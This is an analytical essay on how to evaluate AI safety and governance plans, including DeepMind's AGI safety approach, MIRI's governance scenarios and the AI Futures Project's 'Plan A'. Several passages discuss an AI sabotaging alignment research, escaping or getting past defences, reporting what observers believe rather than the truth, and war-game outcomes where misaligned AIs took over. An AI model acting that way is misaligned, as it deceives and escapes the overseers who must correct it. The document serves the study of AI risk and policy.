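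The drop in confidence may not mean that people have found a particular gap. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which people who explained one thing then claimed to know less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms after trying to explain how a zipper works. So an author who feels humbled by the exercise has not necessarily found the fault in the plan, and a judge should ask which entry the author couldn't fill in. The judge also shouldn't expect the author to become less attached to the plan.

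### Checking the finished chain

Connell and Kubisch say a theory of change should be plausible, doable and testable. It is plausible if evidence and common sense suggest the activities would lead to the outcome. It is doable if the planners have or can get the money, skills, institutions and political support it needs. It is testable if it is specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track its progress. If the resources fall short and nobody can raise more, Connell and Kubisch advise planners to scale back the outcomes first and then the activities.

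BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has a checklist for plans about AI. BlueDot defines a plan as a set of actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?", where "why" includes each actor's motives. A plan should be sufficient, so that the world ends up in a good state if people carry out every action. It should be action-oriented, giving people things to do rather than listing events. It should be feasible, which in BlueDot's view generally rules out asking actors to go significantly against their own interests. It should also be encompassing, covering the whole period and every jurisdiction that matters.

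Each checklist covers something the other neglects. A plan to improve one school could pass all of Connell and Kubisch's tests, because none of them covers whether success would be enough. BlueDot's checklist does, and BlueDot thinks a sufficient plan should probably cover at least misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control. But BlueDot treats learning early whether the plan is working as merely nice to have, which is too lenient for a permanent law.

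BlueDot's checklist is also too demanding for a modest proposal, such as better locks on a data centre. Taplin and Clark's dashed line helps in such cases. They draw it across the chain above the last outcome the group accepts responsibility for, and leave the larger goal visible above it. Someone proposing locks could draw the line above "no thief copies the model", and a judge would then check only the steps below it.

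A plan that involves a pause can still pass the feasibility test if it makes it in the company's interest to pause, as the fine in the test-and-pause plan is supposed to do.

### Finding the assumptions in other people's proposals

Most authors don't list their conditions, so anyone judging the strategy often has to work them out. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, demonstrates a way to do this and applies it to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024. The proposals were OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, a plan from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, a California bill (SB-1047) that the governor vetoed, and a framework from four senators.

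For each proposal they asked why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. A reader can find a proposal's assumptions by comparing the answers. If the "who" is outside auditors and the "how" is testing models, the proposal assumes that enough competent auditors exist and that companies will give them access. Comparing the "how" with the "why" reveals a further assumption, that audits would reduce the danger.

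Four of the five proposals rely on a government with enough technical talent for tasks such as setting standards. Four also rely on an auditing industry that can handle advanced AI, though Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that auditors can lack independence and follow poorly designed standards. All five assume it is useful for companies to disclose information about how they develop AI. The proposals agree much less about which safety techniques work. Only SB-1047 assumes that a developer can completely shut down a model.

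This lets a policymaker act before choosing among the proposals. Funding auditor training, for example, would help four of them. But the counts don't show which assumptions are true, and a proposal that doesn't mention an assumption doesn't necessarily reject it.

Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to act, because the proposals rarely put their measures in order. Anyone judging a strategy should add it, because an actor may no longer exist when it is needed. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave some of the work to its Superalignment team, which the company disbanded the following year. The senators' framework requires developers and providers of computing power to report to an oversight body but includes no penalty for those who don't, so its entry for "reason to act" is blank.

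### Google DeepMind's approach, condition by condition

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a long paper, published in April 2025, on how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AGI from causing severe harm. The company would try to train models that pursue the goals people intend, and would restrict and monitor what they can do in case that fails. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe this as a research agenda with many problems still open, and they do not cover governance. Séb Krier, who later objected to the step-by-step detail of Plan A, is one of the thirty authors.

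Working backwards starts with the end state. The paper covers systems that match or exceed the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and its aim is that they don't "significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide how much harm counts as severe, and they defer the new risks of superintelligence to later research.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" is unusually clear about its five assumptions. The first is that developers will keep using today's general methods, and the second is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. The third is that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030. The fourth is that AI that does research may speed up the development of better AI. The fifth is that gradual increases in computing power and research effort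 will not produce sudden large jumps in ability.

They also explain how these assumptions shape the plan. Powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that a company could quickly add to its current methods. They want AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, because AI may become too capable for people to oversee alone.

They describe what would happen if the assumption about today's methods were false. If progress stalls, much of their research loses its relevance, but much of the danger goes away too. If a different way of building AI takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to fundamentally rethink their approach. An author who explains how each assumption could fail, and how much that would hurt the plan, saves the judge a lot of work.

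In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), Michael Dickens called this the best plan he knew of from a leading AI company. He then listed eight conditions and argued that the whole plan fails if any one of them is not met. He drafted the essay soon after the paper appeared and finished it a year later, when he said he was not sure what the companies' plans looked like. The table compares his conditions with the paper. It also lists suggested signs of failure, which come from neither source.

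| Dickens's condition | What Shah and colleagues assume | Possible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps | No large jumps, but any pace | A small increase in computing power and research produces a model far beyond forecasts |
| 2. There is time to develop safeguards once new abilities emerge | The same, if safety research speeds up too | A company starts using a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready |
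| 3. Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous | The same | Criminals do severe harm with a model below the threshold |
| 4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities | The same | Outsiders find a dangerous ability in a model that the tests had cleared |
| 5. The AI that helps with alignment is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it needn't be aligned | It has to be aligned | Testers catch it sabotaging research |
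| 6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment | More investment may be necessary; how is a question for later | Safety's share of computing power falls as research speeds up |
| 7. AI useful enough to solve alignment is not an existential threat | It may be dangerous, if the defences hold | It gets past the defences in a trial |
| 8. AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Each generation of AI can align the next | Researchers cannot tell whether a new model is aligned |

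Dickens's first condition is stricter than the paper's. Shah and colleagues allow for progress at any calendar speed, as long as ability does not jump ahead of the computing power and research that go into it. *On Google's Safety Plan*, a critique of the paper, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as examples of jumps that had already happened. In the discussion of the critique, someone replying for the team said that these were well within its definition of continuous progress and that its approach should handle larger jumps, but conceded that the team could be wrong about jumps. Anyone judging the strategy should ask how large a jump would refute the assumption of continuous progress.

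The conditions about thresholds and tests match the paper closely. The company adds safeguards against misuse only when it finds a dangerous ability, so if its tests miss an ability, it adds no safeguards for it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may try much harder than the company's testers do. The testers would therefore get extra advantages when they attack the safeguards, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

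Google DeepMind has since revised its Frontier Safety Framework, the published policy that puts this part of the approach into practice. The September 2025 version added a threshold for models that could be very good at manipulating people and extended safety reviews to some models that the company uses on a large scale only internally. The internal reviews matter for the later conditions because the company would probably use an AI system for alignment research internally before offering it to customers.

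Dickens was too generous in praising the fifth condition for offering three ways to succeed, because the plan has less of a fallback here than it seems to. Shah and colleagues write that only an aligned model makes "bootstrapping" possible, meaning the use of aligned AI systems to design and align their successors. Defences against a misaligned model might stop it from doing severe harm, but they would not make it do research as well as it could, and people might not notice if it sabotaged work that is hard to check.

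Conditions 2 and 5 are also connected. If AI research accelerates sharply, people will have very little time to react to each new problem, and the paper's remedy is to have AI take over more of the safety work. There is then enough time only if that AI is trustworthy. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the eight conditions has to allow for such connections.

Condition 6 is the weakest. Shah and colleagues recognize that automated research might benefit AI's abilities more than its safety, and say that safety may then need greater investment, but they leave the method to future work. Google's rules assign some decisions. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response. But reviewing the response to a dangerous model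 is different from giving safety researchers computing power that the company could use to get ahead of its rivals. A judge should ask who would decide how to use that computing power, and why they would choose safety.

The last two conditions need rewording. The paper requires only that the company can align the AI researcher or withstand it, so the researcher need not be harmless. Each generation has to align only a somewhat more capable one, so no single system short of superintelligence has to solve the whole problem. Shah and colleagues think overseers have enough advantages to supervise a moderately stronger system, even if the same methods would fail with superintelligence. One commenter on Dickens's essay described the chain as a series of steps, each with a probability of success that depends on how capable the two systems are and how long the work takes. Dickens is doubtful because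 aligning AI may require moral progress that unaligned systems can't contribute to.

Whether all eight conditions are critical depends on the end state. Dickens was judging a route to aligned superintelligence, which requires bootstrapping. For the systems their paper covers, Shah and colleagues treat automated alignment research as a way to go faster, not as their main aim. As long as AI research doesn't speed up too much, the plan could achieve its stated goal even if bootstrapping never works.

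Dickens said that his list was incomplete, and the paper contains at least two more conditions. One is that dangerous abilities arise in advanced models from a few large developers, not from combinations of parts that anyone could rebuild without the safeguards. The other is that all leading developers adopt similar measures, which Google DeepMind can't bring about alone. This second condition looks critical for misuse, since a criminal blocked by one company can use another company's model.

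### Four scenarios instead of one route

The DeepMind paper describes what one company should do in the future that company expects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and what would have to go right in each. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think the present course will probably lead to extinction.

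In the scenario they favour, Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them. This requires governments to agree on the danger, to monitor the relevant computing power, and to maintain the halt until researchers know how to proceed safely, which might take decades.

In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. To succeed, the country would have to do seven things: stay ahead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any hardware or software limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power.

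Light-Touch is roughly the situation of 2025, in which private companies develop AI with little regulation. Barnett and Scher expect governments to step in once AI becomes important to their armies and economies, and they have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could last.

In the last scenario, Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back from rapid development because rivals would damage their projects. This depends on each project having an awkward level of security, tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage it.

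Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low in the first scenario, the halt, medium under the threat of sabotage, and high in the national project and under light regulation. They list "difficult to implement" separately, as a drawback of the halt. The low rating therefore seems to apply once governments have built the off switch, and anyone judging the strategy still has to estimate how likely they are to build it.

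Dickens thinks the halt depends on the fewest conditions, though he notes that Barnett and Scher don't quite say this. He also admits that the number of conditions matters less than how likely they are to all hold. A plan with two unlikely conditions may be worse than one with six nearly certain ones.

Barnett and Scher cover more possible futures than the DeepMind paper but give less evidence about each condition. They mostly list research questions instead, about 400 in all, such as how governments could monitor computing power during a halt. Those questions may be more useful than another detailed plan to someone deciding which research to fund, but a government deciding whether to commit to a halt would need some of the answers first.

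## Testing a plan with scenarios and counterexamples

Each condition in a plan can look plausible on its own even when no single future satisfies them all. An author who fills in a table of conditions row by row may never notice, because they can picture a slightly different world for each row. A critic can check for this by making the author commit to one particular AI system, by telling a story in which the plan fails, or by asking the author for a story in which it succeeds.

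### One system that is both useful and safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky often finds that plans for aligning AI leave out what the AI is for. Suppose an author proposes a tightly controlled AI that will prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. A critic says that such a limited system couldn't stop a determined government. The author replies that it could, picturing an AI that can outwit that government's best programmers. The critic then says that an AI like that might escape, and the author replies that it wouldn't, now picturing something closer to a clever assistant. Both replies may be correct, but they are about different systems.

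The plan can succeed only if the author's safety measures still work on the least capable AI that could do the job. An author who never specifies the job never has to estimate how capable that AI must be, so nobody can check whether the measures would work on it.

A critic of a vague plan also has to object to every version of it. This is partly why Yudkowsky's 2018 criticism of an approach by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was very long. Once an author says what job the AI would do, it is easier to see whether the job has a deadline that the research can't meet. It is also easier to see whether an AI could do the job without much reasoning about human minds, a kind of reasoning Yudkowsky considers especially dangerous.

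One condition Michael Dickens found in Google DeepMind's plan was that an AI useful enough to solve alignment is not yet an existential threat, which means that u is below s. To test this claim, a judge would pick one system and ask whether it could do the research and whether the company could contain it. An author who passes this test is no longer switching between systems, but may still be wrong about u or s.

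### Stories of failure

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, treats research as a game between two players. One player proposes a way to train an AI. The other looks for a concrete story in which developers follow the proposal and still end up with an AI that works against them. The story has to explain what the AI learned and why the training didn't correct it. If the story is believable, the first player changes the proposal and they repeat the process.

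The centre's 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows, uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People can see the vault only through a camera, and they want the AI to tell them truthfully whether the diamond is still there. The obvious proposal is to ask the AI questions that people can check and reward it for correct answers. In the counterexample, the AI learns to say what a person watching the camera would believe, which produces the same answers during training as telling the truth. Then a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and the AI says the diamond is safe.

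The second player doesn't have to show that the story is likely, because Christiano wants a training method that works even in the worst case. Stories are also quick to write, whereas building an AI capable enough to fail in this way might take years.

That rule is too strict for policy, since someone can tell a believable story of failure about any law, even a good one. A judge also has to ask how likely the story is and whether the author claimed to prevent it. For example, the risk of a theft between two tests doesn't make the test-and-pause plan useless, but it does refute the claim that no dangerous model could ever be stolen. Finding no failures is reassuring only if the people looking were inventive and wanted to find one.

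### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals for handling AGI would fail this test.

Some proposals turn out to have little content. To write a scenario about the appealing idea of "democratic, multinational development of AGI", the author has to decide which countries are involved and what they vote on. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. People recommend retraining as a response to AGI because it helped workers through earlier waves of automation. In a scenario, the office workers retrain for manual jobs, and the author then has to work out how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do those jobs too.

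The group's main question is "what happens next?" Many American AI strategies depend on beating China to AGI, and the group quotes the writer Gwern on what this leaves out. In his scenario, the United States gets there first and demonstrates its system, and China declares a national emergency and expects to have its own within a year. The United States could use that year to hack Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth. These choices carry very different risks, and "win the race" is compatible with all of them. People often present it as a strategy, but it is only an aim on the five-level scale.

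The group also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Suppose that under the test-and-pause plan, a delay would cost a company $200 million, the fine for hiding a failed test is $500 million, and inspectors catch 30 percent of cheats. Cheating then costs $150 million on average, less than the delay, so a company that cares only about money will cheat. If inspectors catch half, cheating costs $250 million on average, and the company does better by reporting the failed test. An author who wrote "the company reports the result" without doing this calculation may have assumed that the company ignores its incentives.

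One reader of AI Futures Project objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act from ego or whim, so nobody should predict their behaviour from national interests. The group had partly anticipated this. It accepts that actors can be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but wants a scenario's author to explain why an actor would pass up an advantage. That is fair, though the author then has to predict what particular people will do.

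Liability law is the group's example of a policy that misses the main problem. The example is set in the world of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast of a race between AI companies. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI system, Agent-4, to do its AI research 50 times faster, but isn't sure that Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it stops, it gives up the lead. A law that makes developers liable for harm may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but the group can't see how it would affect this decision. A company that fears losing to China in two months may not worry much about a lawsuit, and if Agent-4 takes over, there may be no courts to enforce the law.

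Supporters of liability could reply that they worry more about criminals misusing AI, a case where the courts survive, or that liability is just one part of a larger package. The group accepts both replies. But it asks anyone who proposes a marginal measure to find a scenario where the measure matters, and to consider how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the expected future to produce it. A supporter might write a version of 2027 in which OpenBrain's insurers had refused to cover any system like Agent-4. The two sides could then argue about whether insurers would have that much influence, which is more useful than arguing about whether liability is good.

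The group admits that this test has drawbacks. A scenario follows one path, which makes it awkward to express uncertainty, such as by writing that something happens "with 38% probability". Readers can't tell which details the outcome depends on, so they may end up arguing about trivial ones. A busy official needs a short list of ideas instead of a long story. The author may become more confident without becoming less confused, or may get too attached to one future, partly because a vivid story seems likelier than it is. The group also says that passing the test isn't enough to justify believing a plan, but it is still reasonable to require every plan to pass.

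### How Plan A is supposed to work

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a long scenario of its own, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

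In one scenario, AI is the main issue in American politics by the 2028 election, and the next president offers China a deal. Both countries would ban AI research that runs out of control because AI systems do most of it. Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. With research public and progress slower, other companies and countries could catch up, so no single company or government would control all the most capable AI. Each country would regulate its own companies but could see what the other was doing.

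Neither government trusts the other, so the deal depends on tracking computing hardware. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so governments could restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The group behind the scenario estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of the chips, which would go to data centres that both countries audit.

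The group calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds an argument for people who think this is too optimistic. If a tiny share of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's companies, with nearly all the chips, could produce it within months. Anyone who thinks cheating would be easy should therefore be even more afraid of the race. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make the deal easier to enforce.

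If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have many more chips than before and could race faster. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so neither would have to attack the other's home territory to destroy them.

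In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, use other AIs to watch them, and put them to work on alignment. Once researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, people give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons but keep running ordinary government. Kokotajlo thinks expert-level AI would be weak enough to control with fairly ordinary methods and strong enough to transform the economy. The plan specifies one level of ability for both halves of Yudkowsky's condition, so critics can dispute either half.

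### What the authors changed

In an early draft, the two countries agreed to pause before either had an AI that programmed better than any human. According to AI Futures Project, the writers then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story and changed what they wanted governments to do now.

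Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost several billion dollars, and that each new data centre would then cost 0.1 to 1 percent more. Governments could start without the hardware by sending people to check that the chips are cold and switched off, but those chips couldn't serve customers in the meantime. The inconsistency in the draft therefore led to a specific recommendation with an estimated cost.

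The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In many, governments agreed to shut AI down only when it was too late. About ten began with the United States and China interested in a deal like Plan A, and those went better on average. In one, the countries limited computing power but didn't make companies publish their research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like this happened roughly twice. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

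Players in a war game pursue their own interests, so they can expose a step that a plan's author would prefer not to question. These ten games produced stories of failure like the ones Christiano asks for, but they are too few to show how often Plan A would work. Because the players began interested in a deal, the games also can't show whether the two countries would ever want one.

Readers prompted another change after publication. In the scenario, the United States makes the deal with China before it seriously regulates its own companies. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate them first and then ask China to do the same, because China would take the request more seriously and America wouldn't lose time if negotiations dragged on. One possible rule would have companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that research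 and training now take about half. He thinks the rule might slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent and would be fairly easy to enforce, but he has not yet worked it out in detail.

### The authors' odds

Plan A's authors don't expect the world to follow it. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of "Plan A (or something like it)" at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives a range of 3 to 15 percent, and adds that they estimate about a 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. The two ranges may differ because "something like it" includes more outcomes.

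If Friedman's figures are right and the 48 percent applies once governments have adopted the plan, the chance that they adopt it and it stays in good condition for ten years is roughly 2 to 8 percent (0.03 × 0.52 to 0.15 × 0.52). Kokotajlo also gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

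A donor who might spend years promoting the plan needs to know how likely governments are to adopt it. A president deciding whether to propose the deal can influence whether governments adopt it, and needs to know how likely it is to last and what would happen if it didn't.

Kokotajlo thinks a collapse would leave the world no worse off than if there had never been a deal, because the countries would destroy the extra chips and researchers would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. If he is right, a collapse would do little harm, and even a 48 percent chance of one is tolerable. But Friedman argues that data centres that a rival can easily destroy would tempt governments to seize or sabotage them first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. If Friedman is right, the harm could include a war that the deal helped to start. This disagreement therefore matters more for judging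 Plan A than whether the chance of collapse is 48 percent rather than 40 or 55.

### Forecast, recommendation and coherence

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the scenario for the group, called the result an optimistic forecast. He complained that readers can't tell which parts the authors want to happen and which they included for realism. He also wanted a slower handover to AI and advised the authors to remove the dates. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi agreed with Ngo's description and his complaint.

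Zvi replied that critics would have ridiculed a scenario without dates, and added that the authors would prefer a slower handover too. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the AIs build superintelligence soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them until then. So the year in the title is not really a recommendation, but someone who reads only the title will probably think it is.

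The group had written a supplement explaining which parts of the scenario were recommendations and which were predictions. Kokotajlo's rule is that the main proposals are recommendations and everything else is a prediction of what would follow. But he admits that some parts mix the two. In the scenario, the United States pays its citizens a dividend from the profits of AI and pays foreigners less. The group recommends the dividend and some foreign aid, but it chose the smaller payment for foreigners because it thought that was realistic. In the long run, it would like everyone to get the same amount.

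A critic should object to a prediction and a recommendation on different grounds. If the smaller payment was only a prediction, calling it unfair is no objection. And a president might be right to try for the deal with China even if it is unlikely.

Séb Krier, who prefers strategies that keep options open, thinks that so much detail can create "a false sense of coherence". He says it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that it is very difficult to design a coherent one. It argues that scenarios are a bad way to make AI policy recommendations but that all the other ways are worse, since most policy papers let their authors avoid real claims about the future.

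Both sides have a point, because a story can be consistent and still start from false assumptions. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom Zvi quotes, had no idea whether progress would be as fast or alignment as hard as the authors assumed, but he was surprised by how difficult it was to find holes in the conclusions given those assumptions. Krier objects mostly to the assumptions. He doesn't believe the economy will grow by 50 percent in 2032, or that companies can go so quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that legally and reliably replace almost all workers. He compares piling up such assumptions to a highly leveraged bet, where a small error can wipe out everything.

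Another sceptic, Timothy Lee, found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. He doubts that superintelligence could do what the scenario describes, so more detail about the treaty won't persuade him. One author said that almost every disagreement with Krier came down to whether AI much smarter than people is possible. A commenter replied that they fully expected such AI and still doubted the proposals.

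### Whether either country would agree

Friedman's main objection is that the plan assumes the political change it depends on. China would welcome access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved America's lead as an attempt to contain it. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology and leaders change.

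Friedman also thinks the scenario gives each government the other's strengths. The United States can suddenly direct industry as China does, although its data centres are private property, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to approve treaties. China becomes as open to auditors as an American company. He points out that the project's own assessment lists important verification work as not started or not on track, yet the scenario reaches worldwide enforcement in about three years.

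In effect, Friedman asks whether the world of Plan A is in equilibrium. Alexander's account of how the authors wrote the scenario supports the objection. In the scenario, America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America. Authors advising a president can fairly assume that the president takes their advice, but not that Congress, the courts and the AI companies go along, because each has its own interests. A commenter on AI Futures Project described a possibility that the scenario leaves out, in which voters are angry at AI companies, candidates compete to sound tougher, and the government simply takes the companies over.

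Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours his reasons for thinking a deal possible. American officials might want one because they fear losing control of AI, a president or a company using it to seize power, or a war with countries that are falling behind. He thinks China's leaders probably believe that time is on their side, and won't want a deal as long as they believe that. That would change if they came to fear losing control of AI themselves, or realised they weren't going to catch up. As evidence that governments can change quickly, he pointed out that the Trump administration had gone from opposing AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model.

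That reversal shows that an administration can act suddenly against a company at home, but not that it would share research with a rival. Kokotajlo's claim about China is more useful because anyone can check it over time. By his account, a deal becomes less likely if Chinese companies narrow the gap.

Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and clear rules for withdrawal, and would treat Plan A as a distant goal. He could be right about the order, but if Plan A is right about timing, gradual diplomacy may take longer than the few years available.

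### Too many unlikely things

Marius Hobbhahn, who had called for detailed plans in 2025, at first thought Plan A was unrealistic because "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that the problem is very hard and that Plan A is the best plan anyone has. Tyler John had the same first reaction, according to Zvi, and still wants more nimble plans. Hobbhahn's later view is a good reason not to dismiss the plan, but even the best available plan may well fail if it depends on so many unlikely events.

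Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks fewer things have to go right than it seems. He says verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly, and that similar proposals would also be good. If he is right, a reader who counts every event in the scenario as a condition of success will be too pessimistic.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors disagree about which steps are critical. Kokotajlo considers publishing all research the second most important part of the plan, after preventing a runaway acceleration of AI research. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, and one of them told a commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that publishing everything was not a "load bearing" part. The war game that went badly without published research supports Kokotajlo, but it had no strong auditing either, so it doesn't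 settle the question. Kokotajlo also thinks full publication is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen, so Plan A has a much better chance if ordinary auditing is enough.

Nate Soares called Plan A "the best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen", but doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people probably wouldn't listen. But he can imagine the attempt producing evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development completely, so he doesn't think trying the plan would necessarily be fatal.

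Soares could be this specific because the plan stated which AIs would do the research and when. He thinks the plan is wrong about the expert level, since AIs that people can still control may not be able to solve alignment reliably. Someone could test his prediction by giving today's AIs alignment problems whose answers researchers already know and measuring how often the AIs persuade people of wrong answers.

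### Where the detail is

Plan A is much more concrete in some parts than in others. The table gives rough ratings of six parts on the five-level scale, based on what the authors and their critics have written about them.

| Part of the plan | Level | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and auditing chips | Mechanism for each step | Whether China knows where its own smuggled chips are |
| Making new data centres destroyable | Mechanism for each step | Who may destroy them, and what stops anyone from striking first |
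| China's agreement | Mechanism, in dispute | Which concessions each side makes |
| America's decision to offer a deal | Chain of steps | Why Congress, the courts and the companies would go along |
| Deciding whether a new AI is safe | Chain of steps | What counts as too dangerous, which governments would at first argue out case by case |
| Limiting persuasion by AI | Named action | How a tax on it would work |

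Kokotajlo and his coauthors acknowledge several of these gaps. He says they have no strong opinion about the bargaining between the two countries, and in their reply to Krier they say they don't love their own solution to AI persuasion. But most of the gaps are in steps the plan needs in order to succeed. Kokotajlo thinks that if governments adopt Plan A, it will most likely fail because regulators approve an AI that is actually dangerous. Yet the scenario includes a citizens' dividend that grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That detail is no reason to give the plan more credence, because it has almost nothing to do with whether the deal works.

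The detail about verification was more useful because it exposed an inconsistency in the draft, let a critic check the plan's timetable against its own assessment, and gave engineers something to build before governments agree to anything. Friedman rejects the grand bargain but calls verification research and stronger domestic regulators sensible investments. A funder can therefore support both investments without deciding whether the United States and China will ever sign the bargain.

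## Turning a detailed plan into a probability

Adding detail to a plan makes it less likely to happen exactly as written, but it can reasonably raise confidence that the plan's goal is achievable. Plan A doesn't expect events to follow its year-by-year story, and each date and dividend in that story is one more detail that could turn out wrong. But a reader who doubted that governments could ever enforce a treaty on AI may reasonably doubt it less after learning how inspectors would find the chips.

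The same thing happens in ordinary life. Suppose a woman has to get from London to Edinburgh during a rail strike, and her brother gives her a 30 percent chance of making it. She then tells him she will take the 7:40 coach to Leeds and continue with a cousin who is driving north at two. She can't be more likely to arrive in exactly this way than to arrive at all. But her brother hadn't known about the coach or the cousin, so he may now think she has an 80 percent chance of arriving, even if he expects the coach to be late.

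A detailed description can't be more probable than a less detailed version of it when both are judged on the same evidence. But learning that somebody can fill in the details is new evidence, and it can make both descriptions more probable than they were before.

### Three probabilities

Two people who disagree about a plan's chances may be estimating different things. Let A mean that governments attempt the plan, and G mean that the world reaches the goal. Then

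P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A)

where P(G | A) is the probability of reaching the goal if governments attempt the plan. Take an invented treaty on inspecting AI companies. Governments have a 20 percent chance of attempting it. If they do, they have a 50 percent chance of reaching its goal, and otherwise 15 percent. The chance of reaching the goal by any route is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 22 percent. Even if governments attempt the treaty, there may be only a 5 percent chance that every detail goes as described, so the chance that events follow the whole text is 1 percent.

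| Probability | In the example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Events follow the plan as written | 1% | Someone whose own work depends on its exact dates or details |
| The world reaches the goal if governments attempt the plan | 50% | A president deciding whether to attempt it |
| The world reaches the goal by any route | 22% | Someone deciding how much to prepare for failure |

A critic who uses the 1 percent as an argument against the treaty is refuting a claim its author probably never made. The president should compare 50 percent with the 15 percent chance of reaching the goal without the treaty. But governments would mostly attempt such a treaty if AI had already frightened them, and other measures would then work better too. The president should therefore assume equally frightened governments in both estimates.

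The break-even credence applies to the plan's chance of success if people attempt it. Plan A gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, but that mostly reflects how likely governments are to adopt something like the plan, so it isn't comparable to the break-even figure for a president who can propose the deal.

### Multiplying the conditions

A conjunctive plan works only if all of several conditions hold. The probability that they all hold is

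P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

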